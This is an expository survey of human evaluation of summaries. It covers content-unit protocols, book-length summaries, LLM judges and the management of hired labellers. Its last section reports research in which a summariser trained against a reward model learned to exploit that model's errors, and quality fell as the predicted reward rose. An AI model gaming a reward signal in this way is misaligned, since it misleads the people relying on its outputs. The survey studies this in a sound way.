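They choose α for each dataset so that the adjusted score no longer rises with length. For CNN/DailyMail α is 2, so a summary twice as long as the reference keeps 61% of its score. Before the adjustment, the systems CTRLSum, GSum and BRIO led with 44.6%, 44.5% and 44.0%. Afterwards, BRIO was first and GSum fourth.

Even with consistent annotators, an evaluation needs many articles. Liu and colleagues estimated statistical power from repeated samples of their data. They grouped pairs of systems by the gap in their ROUGE-1 recall, an automatic measure of the share of the reference summary's words that appear in the system's summary. With 100 articles, power reached 80% only for systems more than 5 points apart. For systems 1 to 2 points apart, it was about 20% with 100 articles and 50% with 500.

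Checking units gave more statistical power than asking workers to score how similar a summary was to the reference. Scores given without a reference had even more power, but they may not have measured what Liu and colleagues wanted to know.

### Ratings made without a reference

Workers saw no reference under two of these protocols, and under one of the two they did not see the article either, so they could not know whether a summary had left out something important. The 12 systems' average scores under the two protocols still had a correlation of 0.93. Both sets of scores also correlated with summary length, at 0.83 when workers saw no article and 0.88 when they did. The scores workers gave when they saw the article had almost no correlation with the adjusted unit scores.

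In a second round, Liu and colleagues compared four systems, including GPT-3, a large language model that had not been trained specifically on this dataset.

| Summary | Score without the article | Score with the article | Units found | Length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.72 | 3.76 | 27% | 69.5 |
| BART | 3.58 | 3.52 | 37% | 69.5 |
| BRIO | 3.51 | 3.49 | 43% | 66.4 |
| T0 | 3.33 | 3.24 | 30% | 61.6 |
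| Human reference | 2.85 | 2.94 | – | 54.9 |

Workers liked GPT-3's summaries best and the human references least, whether or not they saw the article. GPT-3's and BART's summaries were equally long on average, so length cannot explain why workers preferred GPT-3's. Workers probably also preferred its style.

The two sets of scores could be similar even if workers had checked the summaries carefully against the article, because longer summaries usually cover more of it and a reader can often tell from the summary alone that it is thorough. But careful workers should have found many of the same omissions, and their agreement was only 0.22. Liu and colleagues also examined four workers who had each judged about 20 articles. A worker's scores with the article had a correlation of 0.40 with the same worker's scores without it, but only 0.19 with other workers' scores for the same task.

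The pay may have contributed. Workers received $1 to $3 per task for rating all the systems' summaries of an article. At $12 an hour, that allows at most 15 minutes to read the article and rate a dozen summaries. Liu and colleagues warn that the problem may grow as developers train models on people's preferences, because a model can learn to write what annotators like whether or not it summarises the article well.

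### What one reference leaves out

Checking units reduces the influence of annotators' tastes but rewards summaries for resembling the reference. In the flood example, summaries X and Y tied when there were four references. With only reference 3, X would score higher because it contains all three of that reference's units, while Y contains two. With only reference 4, Y would score higher because it contains two of the three units, while X contains one. The ranking would therefore depend on who wrote the reference.

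The same thing happened with an article in RoSE about a collision between Oscar and the Arsenal goalkeeper. BRIO's summary contained seven of the reference's nine units, and GPT-3's contained three. GPT-3 lost points for leaving out that Oscar was Brazilian and that he came off at half-time. It gained nothing for reporting that television pundits thought the referee should have given a penalty, because the reference did not mention them. Workers who read the article without the reference rated GPT-3's summary 4.00 and BRIO's 3.33.

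CNN/DailyMail's references are also poor summaries to imitate. Fabbri and colleagues' experts rated them 3.77 for relevance, compared with 4.25 for BART's summaries, partly because some references contain links and advertisements for other stories. Systems trained on the dataset, such as BRIO, have had many examples of what its writers include. Unit checking therefore gives those systems an advantage over GPT-3 that may have little to do with how useful their summaries are.

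Liu and colleagues reply that any subjectivity in how they wrote the units should not bias the comparison, because all systems are scored on the same units. This answers objections to how they divided up the reference, but not to which facts the reference contains. They also argue that a dataset's references can define a particular task, such as writing summaries of a certain length, and that RoSE is still useful for testing automatic metrics that compare summaries with references. This is a reasonable defence, but it means RoSE can identify only the system that best recovers the content of CNN/DailyMail's references, not necessarily the one that serves readers best. Liu and colleagues treat collecting better references as a separate task, and plan to explore weighting the units.

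Better references are possible. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), human annotators rated human-written summaries significantly higher for informativeness and faithfulness than summaries from five recent models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. An organiser who wants to know which summaries serve readers best could pay several people to write references for those readers, though this would also mean writing and merging more units.

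A false statement does not lower a summary's unit score as long as the summary also contains the right facts. To find false statements, annotators have to split the system's summary into claims and check each one against the source, which becomes very expensive when the source is a book.

### Smaller units

Atomic content units can also be too coarse. *QAPyramid* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a reference that says a British firm developed a vaccine. A system summary that says the vaccine took 30 years to develop, without mentioning the firm, gets no credit for that unit, although it correctly conveys that someone developed the vaccine.

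They therefore replaced each unit with questions and answers about a single verb, such as who developed something and what they developed. The fixed form made the pairs easy enough for crowd workers to write. After qualifying tests, 31 workers wrote pairs for 500 CNN/DailyMail references, and two others verified each pair, agreeing in 91% of cases. The researchers still had to remove duplicates, which affected about 10% of the data, and write the pairs for about ten references themselves. Each reference ended up with 17 pairs, compared with 11 atomic content units.

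Checking the pairs was about as consistent as checking atomic units, with agreement of 0.74. In 21% of cases a summary contained some but not all of the pairs for a verb, so the smaller units recorded partial matches that larger ones would have missed. But the pairs cost more to check. Three workers each earned $0.20 per verb, or about $4.56 per summary in total with 7.6 verbs per reference, while RoSE's three workers earned at most $1.65 between them. Zhang and colleagues could afford to have people check ten systems on only 50 of the 500 articles.

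### Using language models to write and check units

People write a reference's units once but have to check them again for every new summary, so automating the checking saves the most labour. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o five worked examples and asked it whether a summary contained each question–answer pair. Its answers scored 85 out of 100 on F1 against the crowd workers' majority answers. When GPT-4o checked summaries using the human-written question–answer pairs, 44 of the 45 pairs of systems came out in the same order as in the fully human evaluation. When another model wrote the question–answer pairs as well, the order matched for 39.

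Splitting the task seems to help models as it helps people. A method that asks GPT-4 for a single score put only 32 of the 45 pairs of systems in the same order as the human scores did. The comparison slightly favours the other two methods, though, because they imitate the protocol that produced the human scores.

*The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) measured how much human time such methods save. It evaluated 45 systems that used retrieved documents to answer search queries in up to 400 words. The protocol is almost the same as for summaries of a single text. Assessors from NIST, the US standards institute, list the facts that a good answer should contain and check each answer for them.

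Writing a list of facts from scratch took about 2.5 hours per query, while correcting a list drafted by GPT-4o took about one hour. Using GPT-4o drafts for all 301 queries in the full test set would therefore save roughly 450 hours. Checking 45 answers against a list of 14 facts then requires about 630 decisions per query.

The fully automatic evaluation ranked the systems much as the assessors did when they worked from corrected drafts, with a Kendall's tau of 0.89. For single queries, tau averaged only 0.49, but it rose to 0.66 when people corrected the list and GPT-4o did only the checking. An hour of human work per query therefore makes results for individual queries more dependable, but an organiser who only wants to rank systems may not need it.

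Using the same corrected lists, GPT-4o labelled 27% of the facts as fully present in the answers, while the assessors labelled 36% that way. GPT-4o labelled many more facts as partly present than they did. An organiser can therefore use its checks to compare systems, but should not compare its scores directly with human ones.

A model's draft may also influence the people who correct it, as may happen when professional translators correct error marks made by software. The automatic ranking agreed less well with the assessors' ranking when they had written their lists from scratch, with a tau of 0.73. Part of the drop is due to a smaller sample, since only 20 queries had such lists, but tau was 0.83 on 20 of the queries with corrected drafts. Pradeep and colleagues suggest that the drafts may have anchored the assessors' choices, though the assessors spent an hour on each list, so they probably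 did not simply approve the drafts.

For some purposes, even units written by a model are unnecessary. *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation* (Nawrath, Nowak and colleagues, 2024) compared units written by humans, units written by GPT-4, and whole sentences from the reference. A program checked all of them against the systems' summaries. The table shows how closely the results correlated with human Pyramid scores.

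| Source of the units | Ranking systems, three datasets | Single summaries, very short | Single summaries, short | Single summaries, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.95–0.99 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 | 0.92–0.98 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Whole sentences | 0.93–0.97 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.73 |

Whole sentences, which cost nothing to produce, were about as good as human-written units for ranking systems. Human-written units were clearly better for judging a single short summary, although some of their advantage may be because the checking program was trained on such units.

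More recent methods need even less human work. *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (2026) prompts a model, with nine examples, to split a summary into at most 16 key facts. *SCURank* (2026) uses content units to rank several candidate summaries of the same text. Extracting the units by hand would cost too much for this use.

Researchers still need human judgements to test whether an automatic checker works. *Towards Interpretable and Efficient Automatic Reference-Based Summarization Evaluation* (2023) reuses RoSE's human-written units and labels to train models that extract and check units, so the 150 hours researchers spent writing those units also benefit later evaluations. But new kinds of text need new labels, which remain expensive. For *UniSumEval* (2024), a dataset covering nine domains, detailed crowd annotation of 2,025 summaries cost more than $30,000, or about $15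 per summary.

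## Judging summaries of books and other long texts

An annotator can read a news article in a few minutes, but a 100,000-word novel takes 6 hours and 40 minutes at 250 words a minute. They cannot tell whether a summary is faithful and complete until they have finished the novel. The expert evaluators in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025), which uses 16 novels, earned more than $30 an hour. At that rate, paying one evaluator to read a 100,000-word novel costs over $200, not including the time spent judging summaries.

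Researchers have tried to avoid this cost by splitting books into short passages, by judging summaries without the books, and by hiring people who had already read them. Each method misses some kinds of error.

### Sharing one reading among several summaries

The simplest saving is to have each reader judge several summaries of the same book. If reading takes R hours and judging one summary takes j hours, a reader who judges k summaries spends this long on each:

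R/k + j

The table assumes 6 hours 40 minutes of reading, one hour of judging per summary and a wage of $18 an hour.

| Summaries judged per reading | Time per summary | Cost per summary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 h 40 min | $138 |
| 2 | 4 h 20 min | $78 |
| 5 | 2 h 20 min | $42 |
| 10 | 1 h 40 min | $30 |
| 20 | 1 h 20 min | $24 |

Most of the saving comes from the first few summaries. From the seventh onwards, the judging costs more than the reading.

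Judging five systems costs $210 per book, so $5,000 pays for 23 books. If the score differences between two systems have a spread of 20 points, as in the earlier calculations for translation, an evaluation with 23 books can detect a gap of about 12 points. That is enough to distinguish a good system from a bad one, but not two good systems from each other, unless scores vary much less from book to book.

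### Splitting the book into short passages

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained versions of GPT-3 at OpenAI to summarise whole novels. Their hired labellers took more than 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to summarise it, so the researchers split the task:

1. A program cuts the book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens each. (A token is a word or part of one, so this is about 450 words.)
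2. The model summarises each passage, with its summaries of earlier passages as context.
3. The program joins 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the model summarises them in turn. This continues until one summary covers the whole book, usually after three rounds.
4. Labellers take single steps from this process and either write a summary themselves or choose the better of two by the model.

A labeller needed about 2.5 minutes to read a passage and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries of it. Labellers usually made three comparisons per passage to spread the reading time across them, which brought the average down to 1.8 minutes per comparison.

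Splitting a book into passages saves money because labellers can judge a few passages from each of many books. It does not make checking a whole book cheaper, because reading all 200 passages would still take more than eight hours. A model trained only on judgements from the opening of each book summarised whole books about as well as one trained on judgements from throughout.

Wu and colleagues still had to pay people to read whole books to judge the final summaries. They chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, a website for readers, and assigned two labellers to each. The labellers read the book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. At 12 hours per book, the reading alone would have taken 960 hours. Each book had at least 18 model summaries, so each labeller spent at most 40 minutes of reading time per summary. The two labellers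 agreed nearly 80% of the time on which model summaries were better.

The best model received a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15%, but on average the models did far worse than people. Whole-book summaries scored much lower than the summaries from any single step, so an organiser who paid only for judgements of the steps would have overestimated the quality of the whole-book summaries.

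Labellers miss some errors because they compare each summary only with the text the model was given. After the first round, that text is a set of earlier summaries. If one of them is wrong, a later summary that repeats the mistake still counts as accurate.

A short passage can also mislead the model and the labeller in the same way. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks a character for their hand. The chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model, given only the passage, described it as a marriage proposal.

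Judging passages separately also makes it hard to tell what matters. A clue in a mystery may seem trivial until the end, and resentment may build up through details too small to include in any chapter summary. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. Labellers who had read whole books most often complained that the model confused characters and attributed actions to the wrong person.

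Intermediate summaries make errors easier to trace, because a person can follow a false statement back to the passage where it began. *VeriTrail* (2025) records these links for summaries of 22 recent books, and 14% of the claims in those summaries lacked full support.

### Judging a summary clause by clause

Annotators also have many statements to check when summaries are long. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 162 papers on summaries of 150 words or more and found that 73% included no human evaluation of them. Twenty papers described such evaluation as difficult, slow and expensive.

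Krishna and colleagues compared two ways of judging faithfulness. In one, annotators gave the whole summary a single score. In the other, they decided whether the source supported each clause, and the score was the proportion of supported clauses. The 120 summaries covered science fiction stories of about 5,200 words and biomedical articles of about 3,100 words, both much shorter than books.

When annotators judged clauses instead of giving a single rating, the standard deviation between them fell from 18.5 to 6.8 points out of 100 for stories and from 11.8 to 7.3 for articles. Some of this is arithmetic, because an average of many yes-or-no answers varies less than a single rating. Different people also did the two tasks. Both methods ranked the systems in the same order, so the benefit of judging clauses was greater precision from the same number of summaries. All three annotators gave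 the same answer for 82% of clauses in the story summaries and 74% in the article summaries.

The annotators were freelancers with experience in writing, editing or teaching, paid $15 to $16.50 an hour. In a test with planted errors, freelancers with such experience answered 90% of questions correctly. Workers on Mechanical Turk answered 62% correctly, when guessing would have given 50%.

Annotators can judge a sample of the clauses instead of all of them. When Krishna and colleagues used a random half of the judgements, the summaries stayed in much the same order, with a Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89 against the full results, but the standard deviation between annotators rose by 30% to 40%. Giving each annotator a different random half worked better than giving them all the same one.

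Checking only half the claims in a book summary saves much less than half the cost, because the annotator still has to read the whole book. Suppose that reading the book takes 6 hours 40 minutes and checking every claim in a summary takes two hours. Checking half the claims then saves 12% of the time if the annotator judges one summary, and 30% for five. Sampling also becomes riskier as summaries improve. If only one claim in a summary is false, a random half of the claims will miss it half the time. Krishna and colleagues did not consider this a problem for the systems of 2023, which made many errors.

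They also tested whether software could save time by highlighting the source sentences most relevant to each clause. They planted errors in 50 clauses from human-written story summaries and left another 50 unchanged.

| | No highlights | Highlights by software | Highlights by researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 93% | 92% | 92% |
| Agreement | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Median seconds per clause | 41 | 48 | 40 |
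| Median seconds per clause, first five clauses | 116 | 85 | 60 |

Highlights helped only at the beginning, before annotators knew the story. Even highlights chosen by the researchers saved almost no time overall, so better highlighting software would not have changed the result much. Annotators found highlights most useful when a summary was mostly correct and copied the source closely. If a claim is false, there may be no relevant sentence to highlight, and the annotator has to search the whole text before rejecting it.

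Highlighting is still in use. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) used software to highlight the quarter of source sentences most similar to each claim. Agreement was substantial, but, as with error marks made by software, that alone does not show that highlights help.

### Judging a summary without the book

Some faults are visible in the summary itself. In *BooookScore* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2023), four experienced proofreaders judged the coherence of GPT-4's summaries of 100 recent books without reading the books. They highlighted anything confusing and wrote a question about it, such as "Who is this mysterious man?"

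Proofreaders took about 30 minutes to check each summary, at a cost of $15. Checking all 200 summaries, two per book, took 100 hours and cost $3,000, and the proofreaders marked 1,193 problems. The books averaged 190,000 tokens, or roughly 140,000 words, so reading all 100 once would have taken about 950 hours.

This design catches missing explanations, sudden jumps, repetition and contradictions. For example, one summary said that a character's brother had married Cynthia, who was apparently their mother. But the design cannot catch a false statement that makes sense or an omission that leaves no obvious gap. Claude 2's summary of the novel *A History of Burning* named the wrong woman as a character's mother and left out the entire story of the family's first generation. Nobody could have detected either error from the summary alone.

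Even for coherence, the marks are incomplete to an unknown degree, because only one person searched each summary for problems. When Chang and colleagues showed marked problems to other proofreaders, the proofreaders accepted 79.7% of the human-marked problems as real and 78.2% of those marked by GPT-4. Chang and colleagues then used GPT-4 to evaluate further summaries, and estimated that this saved $15,000 and 500 hours of human work. However, they spent $10,000 on language models for the study, which offsets much of the money saved.

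Annotators can also avoid reading the source by using an existing summary. In *Gavel* (2026), which tests summaries of long legal cases, annotators extracted checklist items from existing case summaries written for lay readers. They needed no legal training and did not read the case documents. Each summary took about an hour, and the annotation cost $3,000 in total at $18 an hour. This method can detect omissions, which *BooookScore* cannot, but only of facts in the existing summary. If a model adds a claim that the existing summary does not cover, annotators cannot tell whether it is true.

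### Hiring people who have already read the book

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *FABLES*, checked summaries against whole books without paying anyone to read the books. They asked freelancers which books from 2023 or 2024 they had already read for pleasure, and hired 14 of them to judge summaries of 26 of those books. Using recent books also made it less likely that the models had been trained on the books or on other people's summaries of them.

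Five models summarised each book, and GPT-4 divided the summaries into short claims, much like the content units in RoSE. The annotator labelled each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, and supplied a reason and quotations. They could search the text, so they did not have to rely on memory. They also commented on the summary as a whole and noted any important omissions.

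The 3,158 judgements of 130 summaries cost $5,200. Each annotator received $200 per book ($40 per summary) for about 11 hours of work. The books averaged 121,000 tokens, or about six hours of reading. Paying annotators to read them at the same rate would have added roughly $2,900. The saving was large, but checking five summaries with quotations took longer than reading the book would have.

Annotators labelled 91% of Claude 3 Opus's claims faithful, compared with 78% for GPT-4 and 69% for Mixtral. These models are now old, but their errors show why the evaluation needed readers. Refuting about half of the unfaithful claims that Kim and colleagues analysed required indirect reasoning, often from several parts of the book. For example, one summary said that a character's father was pressing him to join the family business, when the father was actually paying bribes to get him his dream job.

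In their comments, annotators reported important omissions in 52% of Claude 3 Opus's summaries and 85% of GPT-3.5's. These comments are a less exact measure than the claim labels because annotators did not list every omission. The study also did not systematically check coherence, since annotators saw a list of claims instead of the original prose.

Most of the books had only one judge, because it is hard to find two freelancers who have read the same new novel. Kim and colleagues found a second judge for two books, and the judges agreed on 91% of 115 claims. Most claims were faithful, so the judges would often agree by chance. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.62.

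The method works for popular fiction but not for a company's contracts or an unpublished report, which no freelancer will have already read. Researchers who have to pay annotators to read the texts may have them read very little. For *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025), people checked summaries of only one book, because hiring several annotators to read more would have been too expensive.

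### Whether automatic checkers find the same errors

Kim and colleagues also tested whether a language model could replace the human readers. They gave Claude 3 Opus the full text of seven books and asked it to judge 723 claims, one at a time. Its F1 score was 0.96 for faithful claims but only 0.58 for unfaithful ones. The high score means little because 654 of the claims were faithful, so a checker that called every claim faithful would have scored 0.95. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.39 for unfaithful claims when it received the whole book, and 0.25 when it received only the passages that a search program had selected.

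The readers' labels are also imperfect. In *STORYSUMM* (2024), which covers summaries of short stories, experienced freelancers who judged small units found only two thirds of the errors found by several methods combined. Annotators found the most errors when they were shown a model's suggestions, but they also accepted some of its false alarms.

*Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) applied six automatic metrics designed for short summaries to science fiction, legal and scientific texts. The metrics gave inconsistent scores to summaries with the same meaning, and none was consistently reliable. Language models used as judges can also score summaries too highly. In *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025), people gave five systems average faithfulness scores between 3.98 and 4.42, while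 the model judge's scores were higher and varied less.

Model judges do better at deciding whose summaries are best overall. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, whose datasets include very long documents, people ranked the human summary above each model's in 66% to 90% of cases. Judges including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 70% to 95% of cases, and no model judged its own summaries. The model judges also agreed with people that the human summaries were more faithful. These results support using current models to rank systems, though judges can agree on a ranking without noticing the same errors.

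*LongNovel* (2026) tests error detection directly, with sources of up to about 100,000 tokens. Half of its 600 test summaries contain false content. The benchmark was hard for the models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, although stronger models have come out since.

However, its errors differ somewhat from those that readers find in practice. Models inserted many of them, and other models first labelled the ones that occurred naturally. People then revised the test set, and two annotators who checked 204 of its summaries had an agreement of 0.90. They saw each false summary beside a correct one, which made the errors much easier to find than for someone with a single summary and a novel.

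It is therefore still uncertain whether the best current models can find the unfaithful claims that a reader of the whole book would find. On shorter texts, their judgements can be fairly close to one person's. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), an annotator labelled 492 sentences from 100 summaries, and the most accurate model's labels differed from the annotator's on 10% to 14% of the sentences, depending on the dataset.

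Even an error rate of 10% would be a problem when few claims are false. Suppose a checker examines 1,000 claims, 50 of them false, and misjudges 10% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones. It finds 45 of the false claims but also flags 95 true ones, so only about a third of its warnings are correct. A person could review the 140 flagged claims instead of all 1,000, which would save most of the checking time, but they would still have to know the book.

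## Hired labellers working in batches

Wu and colleagues' work on novels followed two OpenAI projects on shorter texts. Both used human judgements to train a summariser as well as to evaluate it. The researchers could not make tens of thousands of comparisons themselves, so they hired labellers through outside companies. In the first project, in 2019, labellers worked while the model trained, which left little time to check their answers. In the second, a year later, labellers worked in large batches between training runs.

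Hiring outsiders also makes the results more credible, because researchers may favour their own systems, as WMT's did slightly. During the 2019 project, the researchers often labelled summaries themselves because they could trust their own effort, but they were uneasy about publishing the resulting figures.

### Labels gathered during training

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained the language model GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and CNN/DailyMail articles. The method has three steps:

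1. The model writes four summaries of a text, and a labeller from the company Scale AI picks the best. The labeller reads the text only once for all four.
2. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict the labellers' choices. It is an automatic metric built from human judgements.
3. The summariser practises on new texts and adjusts itself to earn higher scores from the reward model.

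The reward model gives each summary a score r. The predicted chance that a labeller picks summary 1 is:

e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂) + e^(r₃) + e^(r₄))

If summary 1 scores 1 and the others score 0, the predicted chance that a labeller picks summary 1 is 48%. Training adjusts the scores to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. The reward model can then score any number of summaries without a person. In this project, 60,000 human labels guided the summariser's training on 2 million summaries.

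A summariser's output changes as it learns, so a reward model that has seen only early summaries may misjudge later ones. The team therefore collected labels throughout training and retrained the reward model 19 times. They kept at least 1,000 requests waiting with the labellers and paused training whenever labels fell behind schedule. Labellers had to supply three quarters of the labels due during training by the time it was half finished.

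This arrangement caused constant engineering trouble. Labelling and both kinds of training ran as one system, so a bug in any part could stop everything, and researchers often had to take the system apart to find the fault. Scale AI also had to return labels quickly, so the reward model might already have learned from some of a careless labeller's answers before there were enough to identify the labeller.

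One bug reversed the sign of the reward while the model was learning to continue stories cheerfully. Labellers followed instructions to reject sexually explicit text, so the reversed reward trained the model to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. They suggest that any labeller should be able to stop a training run.

Labels gathered during training seemed to help. In 64% of comparisons for Reddit posts and 65% for news, labellers preferred the resulting summaries to those of a model whose 60,000 labels were all gathered before training. But results varied considerably between training runs, which were too expensive to repeat. On Reddit posts, a model trained with 60,000 labels won only 40% of comparisons with one trained with 30,000.

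### Models that learned to copy

The summariser learned mainly to select and copy sentences. On Reddit posts it copied whole sentences 71% of the time, and on news articles 98%. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. However, they slightly preferred summaries made by simply copying the first three sentences of the text.

The labellers' preference for copied summaries was partly reasonable, because their instructions told them to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries per model from each dataset, they found that 26 of the copying model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate. For a model trained on human-written summaries, the figures were 8 and 19.

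Ziegler and colleagues also suspected that some labellers looked mainly for copied sentences because this was a quick way to check accuracy. The researchers had failed to notice and correct this during training. A researcher and a labeller chose the same Reddit summary 38% or 46% of the time (the paper gives both figures), while two researchers did so about 60% of the time. Random choices would agree 25% of the time.

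The final evaluation could not show whether labellers had rewarded copying during training, because it used labellers from the same company with the same instructions. If they had, they would reward it again in the evaluation.

### Batches and closer contact

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) separated labelling from training. They sent labellers a large batch of paired summaries, trained a reward model on all the labels collected so far, and trained the summariser. They included summaries from the new models in later batches. Because training did not have to wait for each label, the researchers had time to check the labellers' work.

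The researchers also kept in much closer touch with the labellers, whom they found through the freelancing site Upwork and the companies Scale and Lionbridge. They gave labellers paid training and kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Labellers could ask questions in a shared chat room, attend office hours and sometimes discuss disagreements by video call. They were paid by the hour, so they did not earn more by rushing through comparisons.

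Before reading the original post, labellers wrote down what they understood each summary to mean. This revealed ambiguities that they might have missed once they knew the story. Between 10% and 20% of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool, so the team could compare labellers with one another.

On a subset of the comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. These figures are not directly comparable with those from 2019, because labellers chose between two summaries instead of four, which made chance agreement 50%. Across all the training data, labellers and researchers agreed about 73% of the time. Researchers who had discussed the comparisons with each other agreed about 95% of the time, which suggests that much of the disagreement came from unsettled criteria rather than carelessness.

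The team had trained labellers to share its criteria and dismissed the worst performers, so high agreement shows only that the labels matched the researchers' idea of a good summary, which other readers may not share. Agreement between labellers may not depend on screening, either. In a later OpenAI project with about 40 contractors, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another 73% of the time, while a separate group hired without a screening test agreed 77% of the time.

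Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority choice of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. They usually paid for only one label per comparison, however, because they wanted as many comparisons as possible.

The final dataset contained 64,832 comparisons. Collecting them took thousands of labeller hours and a good deal of researchers' time, but the paper doesn't report the cost. If, for illustration, each comparison took three minutes and labellers were paid $15 an hour, the labels would have taken about 3,240 hours and cost about $49,000. Doubling the number of labels raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points, and on these assumptions the second half of the labels would have cost about $24,000.

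Labellers preferred the larger model's summaries to human-written ones for about 65% of Reddit posts, after an adjustment for length. But the team could not afford to have labellers spend the same number of hours writing summaries for a model to imitate, so it is unclear whether collecting comparisons was the best use of the money.

In 2019, labellers preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to the human-written summary 97% of the time. With the new labels in 2020, simple copying did poorly on Reddit posts. Better labelling probably explains part of the change, although the team had also removed very short human summaries, which tended to be bad.

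Labellers still preferred the first three sentences of news articles to the human-written summaries, rating them 6.23 out of 7 compared with 5.54. The researchers examined 20 comparisons in which this preference was strongest and found good reasons for it. Thirteen of the human-written summaries left out a key point, and ten contained information that was not in the article. A preference for copied sentences can therefore come from careless labelling or from poor reference summaries, and the researchers had to read examples to find out which.

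### Evaluating old versions while training continues

With batches, an organiser can evaluate models asynchronously, with people judging some versions while training continues on newer ones. Suppose a training program saves a new version every hour and a round of human judgements takes three days. A cheap automatic metric can score every version within minutes, so people need to judge only a few finalists.

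| Time | Training and automatic scoring | Human evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Days 1–2 | The program saves 48 versions, and the metric scores each one | The organiser prepares texts and instructions |
| Start of day 3 | The metric identifies the three best versions | The organiser sends labellers their summaries, along with those of the version now in use |
| Days 3–5 | The program saves 72 more versions, and the metric scores them | Labellers judge the four versions, and the organiser checks their work |
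| Day 6 | The organiser compares the metric's scores with the human scores | The organiser chooses a version to keep and starts another round |

At one minute per judgement, judging 784 texts from each of the 48 versions would take 627 hours. Judging only the three finalists and the current version takes 52 hours, or about five hours each for ten labellers. Most of the three days is therefore spent finding labellers, waiting for them and checking their work, so faster reading would shorten the round very little.

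By the time the results arrive, the finalists are at least three days old and there are 72 newer versions. That is too late to guide training from hour to hour, but the organiser can still use the results to decide what to release and whether to keep trusting the metric.

Rounds can be compared only if labellers keep the same standards. Stiennon and colleagues checked this by having labellers compare a fixed model's summaries with human-written ones in most batches. Labellers preferred the human-written summaries about as often in late batches as in early ones, so their standards had apparently not changed much.

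### When the metric chooses what people see

Although labellers can reject a bad finalist, they cannot choose a good version that was eliminated for its low metric score. The finalists are also likely to be versions whose metric scores are too high. Suppose that the true quality of the 48 versions has a standard deviation of 2 points, and that the metric's errors are independent and have the same standard deviation. On average, the version with the highest metric score will score 6.3 points above the average version but be only 3.2 points better. The best of the 48 will be 4.5 points better than the average version, but it may not be among the finalists.

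The problem becomes worse when developers train a model to score well on the same metric. Stiennon and colleagues tested this with an early reward model. During training, the summariser received:

reward = r − β × log(probability under the new model / probability under the original model)

Here r is the reward model's score for a summary. The second term penalises the summariser for writing text to which the original model assigns a low probability, and a smaller β weakens this penalty. The team trained several summarisers with different values of β and asked labellers to compare their summaries with human-written ones.

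Optimising the summariser slightly against the reward model improved the summaries. With further optimisation, labellers liked the summaries less and less, even though the reward model predicted continued improvement. Eventually its predictions were negatively correlated with labellers' judgements, because the summariser had learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. An organiser who used that reward model to choose finalists for human evaluation would have picked some of the worst versions.

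When the team chose summaries by their scores on ROUGE, an older word-matching metric, quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level than with the reward model. ROUGE also agreed with labellers less often as the models improved. The agreement rate was about 57% for comparisons between summaries from models trained only on human-written examples, and about 50%, no better than chance, for the model trained with human feedback.

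The final reward model had a more specific bias towards long summaries. Labellers edited some summaries to improve them. Other people then chose between the original and edited versions, and the reward model scored both. When the edited version was shorter, people preferred it 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

An organiser can reduce these risks by choosing finalists with a different metric from the one used in training. Adding a few randomly chosen versions to each human round would also help by showing whether the metric has been eliminating good ones. WMT (2026) planned to avoid most automatic elimination by having people judge every submitted system except broken ones, with dynamic sampling to limit the cost. It might drop the worst entries that did not follow its rules on open models, but only if it received an extremely large number of submissions.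 It also decided not to publish preliminary rankings based on automatic scores.

### A leaderboard with human judges

*GENIE* (Khashabi, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2021) describes an online leaderboard for researchers who could not organise their own human evaluation. They submitted their system's output, and the leaderboard sent it to Mechanical Turk automatically. It covered translation, summarisation and two kinds of question answering or reasoning. For each submission, the software created the tasks, collected the answers, removed unreliable workers' judgements and published a score with its margin of error.

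The first version of the paper puts the cost at about $80 for 800 translated sentences and $90 for 300 summaries. The revised version puts it at about $600 and $350, or 75 cents per sentence and $1.17 per summary. In the revised version, workers are also promised more than $15 an hour, which probably explains much of the increase.

Even at $600, the results could not separate good systems. On German–English translations from WMT 2021, the two leading systems scored 75.7 and 75.2 out of 100, and a human translation also scored 75.2, each with a margin of error of 2 points. If the scores vary independently, two systems must differ by about 4 points for a comparison to have 80% power. The workers also judged single sentences against a reference, as in the original version of DA, so they probably missed some real differences.

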